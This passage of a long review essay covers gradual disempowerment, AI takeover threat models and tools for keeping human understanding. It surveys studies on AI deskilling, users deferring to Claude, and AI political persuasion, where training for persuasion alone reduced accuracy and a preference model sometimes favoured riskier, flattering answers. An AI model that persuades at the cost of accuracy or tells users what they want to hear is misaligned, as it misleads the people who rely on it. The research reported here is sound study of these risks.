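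Finnveden would also consider laws, including one that would forbid companies to pay for favourable treatment in somebody else's AI system. A supermarket chain could run its own promotional chatbot, but it could not pay the maker of a general assistant to praise its shops. He is more cautious about laws against blatant falsehoods. These might work with a high threshold and fair judges, but they could also become a political weapon, much as *Truthful AI* had warned.

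### Which work would last

Much of this work could be obsolete within a couple of years. Finnveden prefers methods that improve with more computing power because of the "bitter lesson", the observation that such methods tend to beat ones that build in human knowledge. By that standard, detailed expert instructions for analysing policy would probably not last. A system that writes its own practice questions and grades the answers would do better, because more computing power lets it produce more practice. Training on artificial data and other general techniques matter a great deal for epistemic tools, but he would leave them to AI companies, which will develop them anyway.

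Some useful work also has to start early. Developers could train a model on data in the order people wrote it, which would give the model practice at predicting what came next in history. Finnveden points out that no company will try this on an expensive model without smaller trials, and that a company must decide to do it before training begins. Studies of how people reason with AI are also urgent, because researchers can test an AI system on past events by withholding recent history from it, but they cannot make people forget what happened.

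Work that doesn't last may still be worth doing, because its developers gain skills and a good demonstration can persuade companies and governments to invest. Finnveden calls this an indirect strategy and is only somewhat in favour of it. It is much easier than improving AI for the long term, but he doesn't know whether demonstrations of forecasting or analysis would change anyone's mind, or whether people mostly go by how clever an AI model seems. Similarly, human forecasters' methods are useful but have not spread widely, and he guesses this is because they don't help outsiders enough to beat experienced professionals. He expects AI to be adopted more easily, since its developers already measure performance in numbers and its advantages will keep growing.

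### Bringing the tools forward

In 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt turned this concern with timing into a general plan. *AI Tools for Existential Security* accepts that companies will develop most valuable applications soon after they become possible, and that nobody is likely to bring an important one forward by decades. But it also argues that the market "has gaps, and needs time to work". Money and talent are pouring into AI because many opportunities remain untaken. Extra work might bring forward an obviously profitable or fashionable application by only weeks or a few months, but it might gain many months or even years for one that is harder to imagine or pays badly.

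The argument then depends on how fast AI improves. When progress is fast, a tool built on this month's models may be far better than one built on models from six months ago. Starting earlier may also put protections in place before the danger arrives, but a footnote in Forethought's PDF version adds that this is not always enough, because people also need time to build systems on top of the new capability. For example, a program that can check claims does not help a legislature much until someone connects it to the legislature's documents and trains the staff.

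Developers can bring a tool into use sooner in four main ways. They can collect the data it needs, such as a set of identified mistakes in past decisions, and devise tests that reward progress. They can write software around existing AI models to make them more useful, even if the next generation of models makes that software unnecessary. They can persuade companies or governments to devote more computing power to the tool. As AI takes over research, the allocation of computing power may increasingly determine which applications improve. Or they can work on obstacles outside AI by improving the interface, building a trusted brand or preparing institutions to adopt the tool. For a legislature, these obstacles are probably the largest.

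People can usually speed up the development of a tool without anyone else's agreement, but to slow a dangerous technology they have to persuade nearly everyone capable of building it. Appendices published by Forethought give this as a major reason to focus on acceleration, along with the fact that few people will oppose a useful application. According to the appendices, automated negotiation probably would not speed up AI in general, beyond attracting some extra investment, but tools that automate research might. They list any such effect as a drawback.

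Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wanted about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk to focus on this area immediately, and thought more than half might reasonably do so later. Those figures cover collective epistemics along with automated safety research, information security and screening for dangerous viruses, and some of these might be a better use of people's time than collective epistemics.

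Suppose a group of governments will make its critical decisions about AI between month 12 and month 24. A company plans to release a useful advisory tool in month 18, so the governments would have it for six of those twelve months. A charity could fund a project to finish the same tool in month 15, which would give them nine months with it. The project gains three months if the company would otherwise have released its tool in month 18, but there is a 60 per cent chance that the company would have released it by month 15 anyway, in which case the project gains nothing. The expected gain is therefore 40 per cent of three months, or 1.2 months.

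The average can hide the importance of timing. If one decision in month 16 outweighs all the others, the project would be worth a great deal, because it would raise the governments' chance of having the tool in time from 60 per cent to 100 per cent. But the same speed-up from month 30 to month 27 would be useless, because the decisions would already have been made.

Delays in adoption also affect the calculation. If the governments need ten months to trust a new tool, they would start using it in month 28 without the project and in month 25 with it, both too late. If they needed only six months, they could start using the charity's tool in month 21. The charity might therefore do better to spend some of its money on trials inside ministries than to spend it all on an earlier release.

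### Would companies build them anyway?

The 60 per cent in the example represents the main objection to the premise that extra effort now changes the outcome. Companies have obvious reasons to build many of these tools anyway. Investors pay for accurate forecasts, politicians want to know which policies will be popular, and firms negotiating a merger would buy software that found them a better deal. General progress in AI improves all of these products. A charity that builds a slightly more accurate forecasting system is therefore likely to gain very little time.

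If the charity's tool displaces a company's version, the tool will fall behind unless the charity keeps paying to improve it. Later advances can also make an entire approach worthless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Besides work that the market rewards poorly, Forethought's appendices suggest work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments with human participants. They also suggest general resources, such as good datasets, which are likely to stay useful when the models change. A successful demonstration could lead companies to develop such tools themselves, by showing that there is a product to build.

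The objection is weaker for tools whose value depends on many people sharing them. A company can sell each party an adviser that helps it win arguments, but it has less reason to build one that every party trusts, because much of the benefit goes to citizens who never pay for it. Public tests of whether AI systems mislead people have the same problem, and the companies being tested may prefer that nobody publishes the results. The case for extra effort is strongest for work like this and for helping legislatures and ministries use existing tools. Even there, it rests on reasoning about incentives. Neither Finnveden nor Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give an example of someone speeding up the development of such a tool and measuring how much time that gained.

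### A year of decisions or decades of decline

Critical decisions that fall within a single year fit a takeover scenario, which is the danger Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mostly have in mind. When they mention losing control of the world, they mean losing it to misaligned AI that seeks power. If the finance committee instead loses control of the economy over twenty years, three months is just over 1 per cent of that time.

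Finnveden's arguments about path dependence apply better to gradual loss of control than his estimate does, because the estimate concerns takeover. A gradual decline leaves time for trust and habits to form, and a method that parties adopted early, good or bad, could influence decisions for decades. There is also a gradual danger that people will use AI assistants to shut out opposing views, and that their judgement will decay once their influence no longer depends on it.

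In the January post, Finnveden proposes a tool aimed almost exactly at the committee's problem. It would quickly explain difficult subjects and events to officials, which he thinks "might somewhat extend the time" in which people can keep up. In Christiano's 2021 story, AI tutors did the same for the whole public, but people still could not keep up with the economy. A few extra years would be worth more if officials used them to keep enough bank staff who can assess a loan than if they spent them reading better summaries while the last of those staff retired.

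## Gradual disempowerment, and whether understanding is enough

While a country still has bank staff who can assess a loan, its legislature can threaten to do without the automated lenders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, January 2025) makes this point about society as a whole. It argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without people. If AI can do the work instead, that reason disappears, even if every AI system does what its operators ask.

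People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also steer them without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it, but Kulveit and colleagues think it probably matters more.

### What happens when people are no longer needed

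In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour. Businesses therefore depend heavily on customers who earn wages. If AI takes over most jobs, wages no longer reach households, and AI systems also begin to choose suppliers and investments. As in Critch's stories, firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to faster rivals. Employers and students stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make worthless, so some skills disappear before AI can replace them. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete, so rising pay can be a misleading sign of safety.

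People might still live well on investments or state benefits while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has depended on people too. An idea that ruins the communities that believe it tends to die out with them, which has set a rough limit on how harmful ideas can become. The limit weakens if AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and occasionally hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight,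 but the pattern survived partly because machines reproduce it easily. Societies also took decades to learn to recognise spam and addictive social media, and AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them.

Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which an automated force might not do. The best real-world evidence for this part of the argument comes from *rentier states*, which rely on income from sources such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. These governments tend to be less responsive to the public, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive too. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so a government that depends less on its citizens doesn't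 always become less responsive to them.

### How each loss speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the influence these systems have on one another can spread harm, although people often expect it to correct harm, as when a government regulates an industry. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers can likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make replacement easier, and the extra profit pays for more of both.

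Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose the imagined finance committee taxes the automated firms and pays every citizen an income. This supports household budgets, but citizens then depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on their earnings. If the legislature regulates what AI systems may tell people, it gains power over what voters hear. Giving voters more direct control makes the government more exposed to whatever shapes their opinions.

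*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost their influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. By this test, a country can automate most of its work without becoming permanently disempowered if its people can still challenge and change the arrangements.

### What Kulveit and colleagues say about understanding

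*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which markets are too fast and complicated for people to regulate, citizens need AI to follow the law, and officials need more AI to review an AI system's decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business even though the assistants distort the judgement of the people in them, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing part of it.

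But *Gradual Disempowerment* treats the loss of understanding mostly as a consequence of handing work to AI, and as only one of several things that make the process hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues say people would "not necessarily" notice the process and coordinate to stop it, mainly because those who gain from automation will use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. The paper therefore only moderately supports the first premise, that people lose control partly through misunderstanding.

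"Gradual Disempowerment" first proposes tracking AI's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. It also proposes taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but says these limits are likely to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a company gives up by following a rule, the more it gains by evading it, and countries that hold back may fall behind those that do not.

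Kulveit and colleagues include tools for understanding among the ways to strengthen human influence. They recommend investing in forecasting and in tools for collective cooperation and bargaining. The forecasting would include *conditional prediction markets*, where people bet on what will follow if, say, a government adopts a certain policy. They also list faster democratic processes, AI delegates that argue on behalf of individual people, and requirements that people be able to understand what AI systems produce. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they lack a convincing picture of what success would look like.

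Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, later gave understanding more prominence. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he said that societies need much better forecasting, coordination and ways of making sense of events before people lose real power. He said the work is in one sense not neglected, because hardly anyone opposes better institutions, but he thought too few people were designing institutions around language models with such high stakes in mind. He was also helping to train a model only on text written before about 1930, so that researchers could test forecasting methods on past events, much as Finnveden had proposed.

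Douglas, one of the paper's two lead authors, published his own agenda, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, in May 2025. He wants researchers to simulate societies of hundreds of AI agents and see how well they escape bad situations that no single agent can fix. He also hopes for a theory of a "friendly Leviathan", a social order strong enough to restrain competition but not so strong that it dominates its members. This is the hardest part of the problem, and his best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned early forms of general AI to help them reason it through.

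### Seeing it happen and failing to stop it

The main objection to treating tools for understanding as safety work is that people may see exactly what is happening and still be unable to stop it. Duvenaud illustrates this with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs. They could see industry growing, but most of the new wealth went to other people, and Duvenaud believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Kings similarly went from absolute rulers to figureheads.

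These comparisons only partly support the objection. Aristocrats could see factories open without knowing how much they would matter in fifty years, and one with a good forecast might have sold land and bought railway shares. Economic change was also not the only reason English kings lost power. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in history and wants historians to improve on his account.

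His prediction for modern democracies is a more direct challenge. He expects voters to fear for their jobs and to elect politicians who promise to protect them or to keep humans in charge. The promises fail because any government that kept them would fall behind its competitors, and voters grow more frustrated with each election. Unemployed people would also have more time to protest, and he thinks governments would respond by restricting civil liberties. In this account, people understand enough to act, so the second premise is true, but they no longer have the power to succeed, so the third is false.

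History partly supports the second premise. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who campaigned in 2023 for rules on AI. He argues that the highly skilled workers whom AI threatens may organise better than earlier workers did. But he expects people whose living depends on AI companies to form a rival bloc to defend AI, and he notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. These cases show that people resist when they feel threatened, but not that better information would make them resist earlier or choose better targets.

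### When shared knowledge helps

Sometimes people fail to act only because they misjudge one another. Suppose a hundred loan officers are considering a strike that will work if sixty of them join. Eighty would join if they expected enough others to, but each thinks her colleagues are too frightened. A poll they all trust could start the strike by showing them they are wrong. But if the bank can already lend without them, it loses little even if all hundred walk out.

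Competition between countries is harder, because each may gain by breaking an agreement. Suppose two neighbouring countries decide every year whether people or AI will run their banks. Each gains 3 points if both keep people in charge, and only 1 if both hand over to AI. If only one hands over, it takes its neighbour's business and gains 5, while the neighbour gains nothing. If they choose only once, each scores more by handing over, whatever the other does. Both governments can understand this fully and still finish with 1 point each instead of 3.

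If the two countries face this choice every year, they can agree to keep people in charge for as long as neither cheats. A country that breaks the agreement gains 5 points in the first year and 1 in every later year, while keeping it would bring 3 a year. A country does at least as well by keeping the agreement if, in any year, there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the contest will continue into the next. If its neighbour needs two years to discover the cheating, the cheat gains 5 points twice, and that chance must be at least 71 per cent for the agreement to hold. A tool that exposed cheating within a year could therefore make some agreements possible. It would not help if the first country to hand over control gained such a large lead that its neighbour could never respond.

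These examples suggest how tools could help people keep power, but also why information may not be enough. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that better institutions alone will be unstable if people lose their economic value. They want to spread technology that keeps people economically useful for as long as possible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that losing this value would kill huge numbers of people. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, he argues that measures targeted more narrowly than the usual proposals would achieve more for the same effort. If Drago and Laine are right, a forecast is most useful when it leads a legislature to protect its bargaining power early, while that is still fairly easy.

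### Could people deal with the problem later?

Tom Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he wrote after a couple of days with the paper and describes as rough notes, he argues that people would have time to study a gradual process as it unfolded, and would have powerful AI to help. He contrasts this with an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup, where it may be too late to respond by the time people can clearly see it coming.

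Davidson also doubts that the process would disempower everyone. People would stop earning wages, but some would own the companies and machines, and well-aligned AI could invest their money for them. Governments could tax what AI systems earned. He thinks this would leave economic power with a small number of people, which he considers a serious danger. He guesses that if developers solve technical alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

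Like Carl Shulman in his debate with Critch, Davidson expects that if alignment has been solved, truthful AI would warn the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies, and that these people would cooperate. He adds that they could keep an agreement because they would deal with one another repeatedly, just as the two countries can when they face their choice every year.

This reply assumes that many of the tools at issue will exist. Davidson relies on truthful advisers and technology for coordination, and he suggests that AI representing each person's political interests could fix many problems of oversight. The main difference between him and people who want to fund such tools is that he expects the tools to follow once alignment is solved. They therefore disagree largely about the fifth premise, that work done now changes the outcome. If companies do not supply good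 advisers in time, Davidson's plan to deal with the problem later becomes much weaker.

Davidson himself describes how truthful tools could exist and still fail. In the most plausible version of gradual disempowerment he could construct, there are about twenty leading AI companies, and most customers prefer systems that play down the danger. These systems become more reliable on questions customers can check, but mislead them about the long-term future. Some companies still sell truthful AI, but most people ignore rigorous studies showing that their own systems are worse, and treat warnings from users of truthful AI as attacks on their status. People who want the truth also tend to start fewer AI companies, so they control less and less of the economy. This scenario challenges the second premise more strongly than Duvenaud's frustrated voters do, because most people reject the understanding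 they are offered, and a better tool would not change much unless they also wanted to use it.

Waiting also works only if someone notices the problem in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. Davidson expects people to have years to respond, but Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that people gradually lose some of their power and misaligned AI then takes the rest, perhaps quickly. In that case, there would be much less time to respond.

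The third premise also depends on who "people" are. Davidson's argument that the leaders would keep their power if well informed is fairly strong, provided their AI is aligned with them, but it gives everyone else much less reassurance. The finance committee's voters could have excellent information and still depend on a few owners and officials who no longer need their work.

### Is the danger too vague?

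Several critics say the paper doesn't explain in enough detail how people would lose power. Davidson cannot see how the process would disempower Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies. He wants examples of harmful things that competition would force them to do, and an estimate of how strong that pressure would be. A commenter on Douglas's agenda could not form a coherent picture of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims.

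The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper "one of the smarter arguments" he had seen but was far from convinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asked when humans had ever been in control. He expects AI to remain fairly decentralised, with "checks and balances forever", and thinks a serious model would show that AI systems around the world are unlikely to collude against people. But the paper's argument does not depend on collusion. In its account, people could lose control through companies and governments each responding to their own incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to why checks and balances might fail. Cowen's question about control is harder to answer, because showing that people are losing influence requires some idea of how much they have now.

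Jedlička thinks that gradual scenarios underestimate public resistance, and that the paper assumes countries' futures will be too similar. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's control of its economy could lead to quite different outcomes from those in the United States. This weakens the prediction that disempowerment would be global, although competition might still push countries in the same direction.

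Douglas concedes that he and his co-authors did not explain every part of the argument well, particularly the parts beyond competition. In his agenda, he says that indicators of disempowerment are the project he would most like to do but is not working on. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was helping to develop a Gradual Disempowerment Index. To build such an index, researchers have to decide what it means for a group to want something and estimate what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. Duvenaud was not sure that even the share of people with jobs would be the right thing to measure.

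## What has been measured about AI and human understanding

Most studies of how AI affects human understanding have measured individuals rather than societies. Researchers have counted the growths that doctors find after months of working with AI, tested students after taking away their chatbots, and measured how much a conversation with AI changes people's political opinions.

The premise that people lose control partly because they stop understanding their world combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others. People may lose skills or never acquire them, they may defer to AI even when they could still judge for themselves, and a society may lose the ability to control its direction. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person has lost a skill but no control over where to go. Studies from 2025 and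 2026 give mixed evidence on skills and some evidence of deference. None of the main studies measures whether a society can still control its direction.

### Doctors after months with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

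In August 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies performed without AI software at four Polish centres. It compared the three months before the software came into routine use with the three months after. Across 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 doctors, the detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The plausible range for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected this experience to protect the doctors.

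Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so the mix of patients examined without AI may have changed once the software was available. The season or some other trend could also have affected the rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* treated the result as an early signal and found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find that doctors became worse at colonoscopy after using AI software. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate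 was 28.3 per cent before the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with the software and 36.3 per cent afterwards. None of the changes between the first and last periods was statistically significant.

The Norwegian trial was large enough to suggest that a lasting loss of skill of the size seen in Poland is unlikely. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31 per cent, after adjusting for differences between patients. In Norway, the change in the odds for all 13 doctors together plausibly lay between an 18 per cent fall and an 11 per cent rise. But the two studies counted different growths, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Those doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden some loss of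 skill.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their work on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that can switch the software off, but less so for gradual disempowerment, in which people go on using AI indefinitely, as the Polish doctors did.

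Other studies found gains. Pedersen and colleagues cite three years of observations by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unassisted detection rates did not fall after the software was introduced, and the doctors with the highest rates improved faster than before. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better in their independent work than doctors who had trained without it, though the study included only six doctors.

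### Students who never learn the skill

Over decades, what new workers learn may matter more than what experienced ones forget. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on this. It involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some without AI.

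KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test that they took alone. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems correctly, but did no better or worse on the test than those who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues think the first group used the chatbot as a crutch. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students with AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

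This was a randomised experiment, so it is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study. But it covered four 90-minute sessions at one school, with a model that is now years out of date. A fairly simple change to the chatbot also removed most of the harm in the experiment.

*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week article, describes a Stanford review from November 2026 by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. By the end of June, their collection held 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. In those 52, students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand something than when they used it to produce work, though neither use was consistently helpful or harmful.

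Several of the 52 resemble the Turkish result. Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Canadian beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but understood little of the code. On an American mathematics platform, students began to spend less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems involving graphs. They then did worse on the first kind in supervised tests.

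About as many studies found that AI helped students learn. American college students who used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI. American high school students who used an interactive AI tool outperformed those who used a digital textbook, both immediately and several days later. Other studies found no difference between AI tutors or hint systems and ordinary materials. In one experiment, the students who gained most were already good at questioning and checking AI output, so AI may widen the gap between people who can check it and people who can't.

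Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains or losses last beyond the short term. Most of the papers in their collection are preprints, and most of the new studies took place in universities rather than schools. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, describes another review that judged recent large syntheses favourable to AI in education to be deeply flawed.

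### People who hand over their judgement

People can keep a skill but stop using it, and *Who's in Charge?* looked for this in real use of AI. Two Anthropic researchers, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, wrote it with Douglas and Duvenaud, who had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. AI models read and rated the conversations to protect privacy.

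The models screened for the risk that a user would come to believe something false, let Claude decide what was right or wrong, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. For example, some users asked Claude to write every line of their messages to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged. Others asked whether a partner was abusive, accepted Claude's judgment and ended the relationship.

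Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. For an assistant with a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000. Moderate and severe cases were concentrated in personal matters, making up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with about 5 per cent of those about society and culture and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

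Most of these figures measure risk rather than harm. The study found clear signs that a user had acted on a false belief in about one conversation in 2,100, and that a user had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. Users who sent messages that Claude had written often regretted it immediately, but most of those who took on false beliefs kept believing them. This makes false beliefs harder to correct and to count, because users who don't discover the mistake don't return to complain.

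Users also gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to ordinary ones. Approval ratings are a proxy for whether an assistant has helped, so this is a small, real case of the gap that Christiano described in 2019. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answer people would like better. Although the model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes rated the riskier answer higher. Davidson's scenario, in which customers choose AI that tells them what they want to hear, depends on something like this happening on a much larger scale.

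Moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But this trend comes from conversations on which users chose to leave feedback, and the people who leave it may have changed. The ratings are also fairly coarse. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so a case could be rated severe by the model and moderate by the human and still count as agreement.

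The study has no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that some of these users would have been worse off asking a friend or an internet forum instead. It also covers only single conversations, so it cannot show whether anyone came to rely on Claude more over time. Walker and colleagues found a modest reason for hope in education research, where working on a problem alone before consulting AI can temper people's trust in its answer.

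### Persuasion and accuracy

AI can also change the minds of people who haven't asked for its advice. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest test of this to date. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. The conversations covered 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

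Conversations with an AI model lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved participants' opinions by about 9 points, relative to the opinions of people who had no conversation. In one experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people feared most, added less than 1 point. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best.

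Christiano had argued that persuasion is easy to improve by trial and error because it is easy to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues put this into practice by training a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which of several possible replies would shift a person's opinion most, and then always sending that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model. It also made the small model's claims slightly less accurate.

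The loss of accuracy was larger for one version of GPT-4o, which made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to concentrate on information and 78 per cent of the time under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by about 16 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

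The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When one model was told to make things up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. More likely, models persuade by making many claims, and are less careful when they make a lot of them. Another training method made the models almost 5 points more accurate without clearly changing how persuasive they were. So a model does not have to be less accurate to be convincing, but a developer who trains only for persuasion has no reason to keep the claims accurate.

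Changing someone's mind also does not necessarily damage their understanding. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate overall, and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. Other experiments have used similar conversations to talk people out of false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement, so their results do not show whether participants knew more or less about the issue afterwards. Finnveden's proposed test of people's knowledge before and after a conversation would help to answer that.

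The participants were also paid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot, and they see this as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion in practice. They expected that AI might come to outdo even elite human persuaders, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later reported that it does in written conversation.

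### More mathematics than people can read

Mathematics is one field where AI has produced knowledge faster than experts can absorb it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems and that the manuscripts contained results on 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of these problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

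Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses from mathematicians over the next few days. Henry Wilton cared about more than a dozen of the problems on the list, and expected checking and digesting all the proofs to take months. At a glance, he thought the quality of the writing varied wildly. Nicholas Williams welcomed the new facts but wrote that "the end goal must always be human understanding". theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted a writer who thought most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts.

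Some of it was easier to follow. Roman Sauer quickly recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two problems that had seemed unrelated. The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. The writer on Mathstodon also mentioned a colleague who had asked Claude for a clearer version of one proof and received it. AI can therefore help people understand the proofs it produces, and an expert can check whether an explanation of a proof is good.

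Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which people or AI can write a proof so precisely that a program can check every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians have had to trust one another because none of them can personally verify every result their work relies on. With Lean, a reader can rely on a theorem without following its proof.

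The reader still has to know which theorem the program checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, says that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. It adds that readers need to run certain tests on AI-written code before relying on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically. For about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, according to the post, the code does not state the paper's main result. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. OpenAI also withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had come with Lean code, because of a sign error.

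Even a perfect check of a proof shows only that the statement is true. Mathematicians also want to know why it is true and whether the same idea would work on another problem. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are optimistic about AI and want far more mathematics in Lean, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) they warn that rushing to translate everything would probably do lasting damage.

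Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for trusting an answer without understanding it, because a program can check the answer. A finance committee has no such program to check a claim that its subsidy lowered food prices. Mathematicians can also take years to read and understand a theorem, whereas an automated lender's decision takes effect at once.

The mathematicians' deeper worry was about the direction of their field. Wilton wrote that open problems give the field its structure and long-term goals, and that OpenAI's release had removed many of them before mathematicians could prepare. Henry Bradford feared that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. If so, fewer people would be able to decide which questions were worth asking. These reactions come from people who chose to write in the first few days, and nobody has yet measured how much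 of the new mathematics their field has understood.

### From individuals to a society

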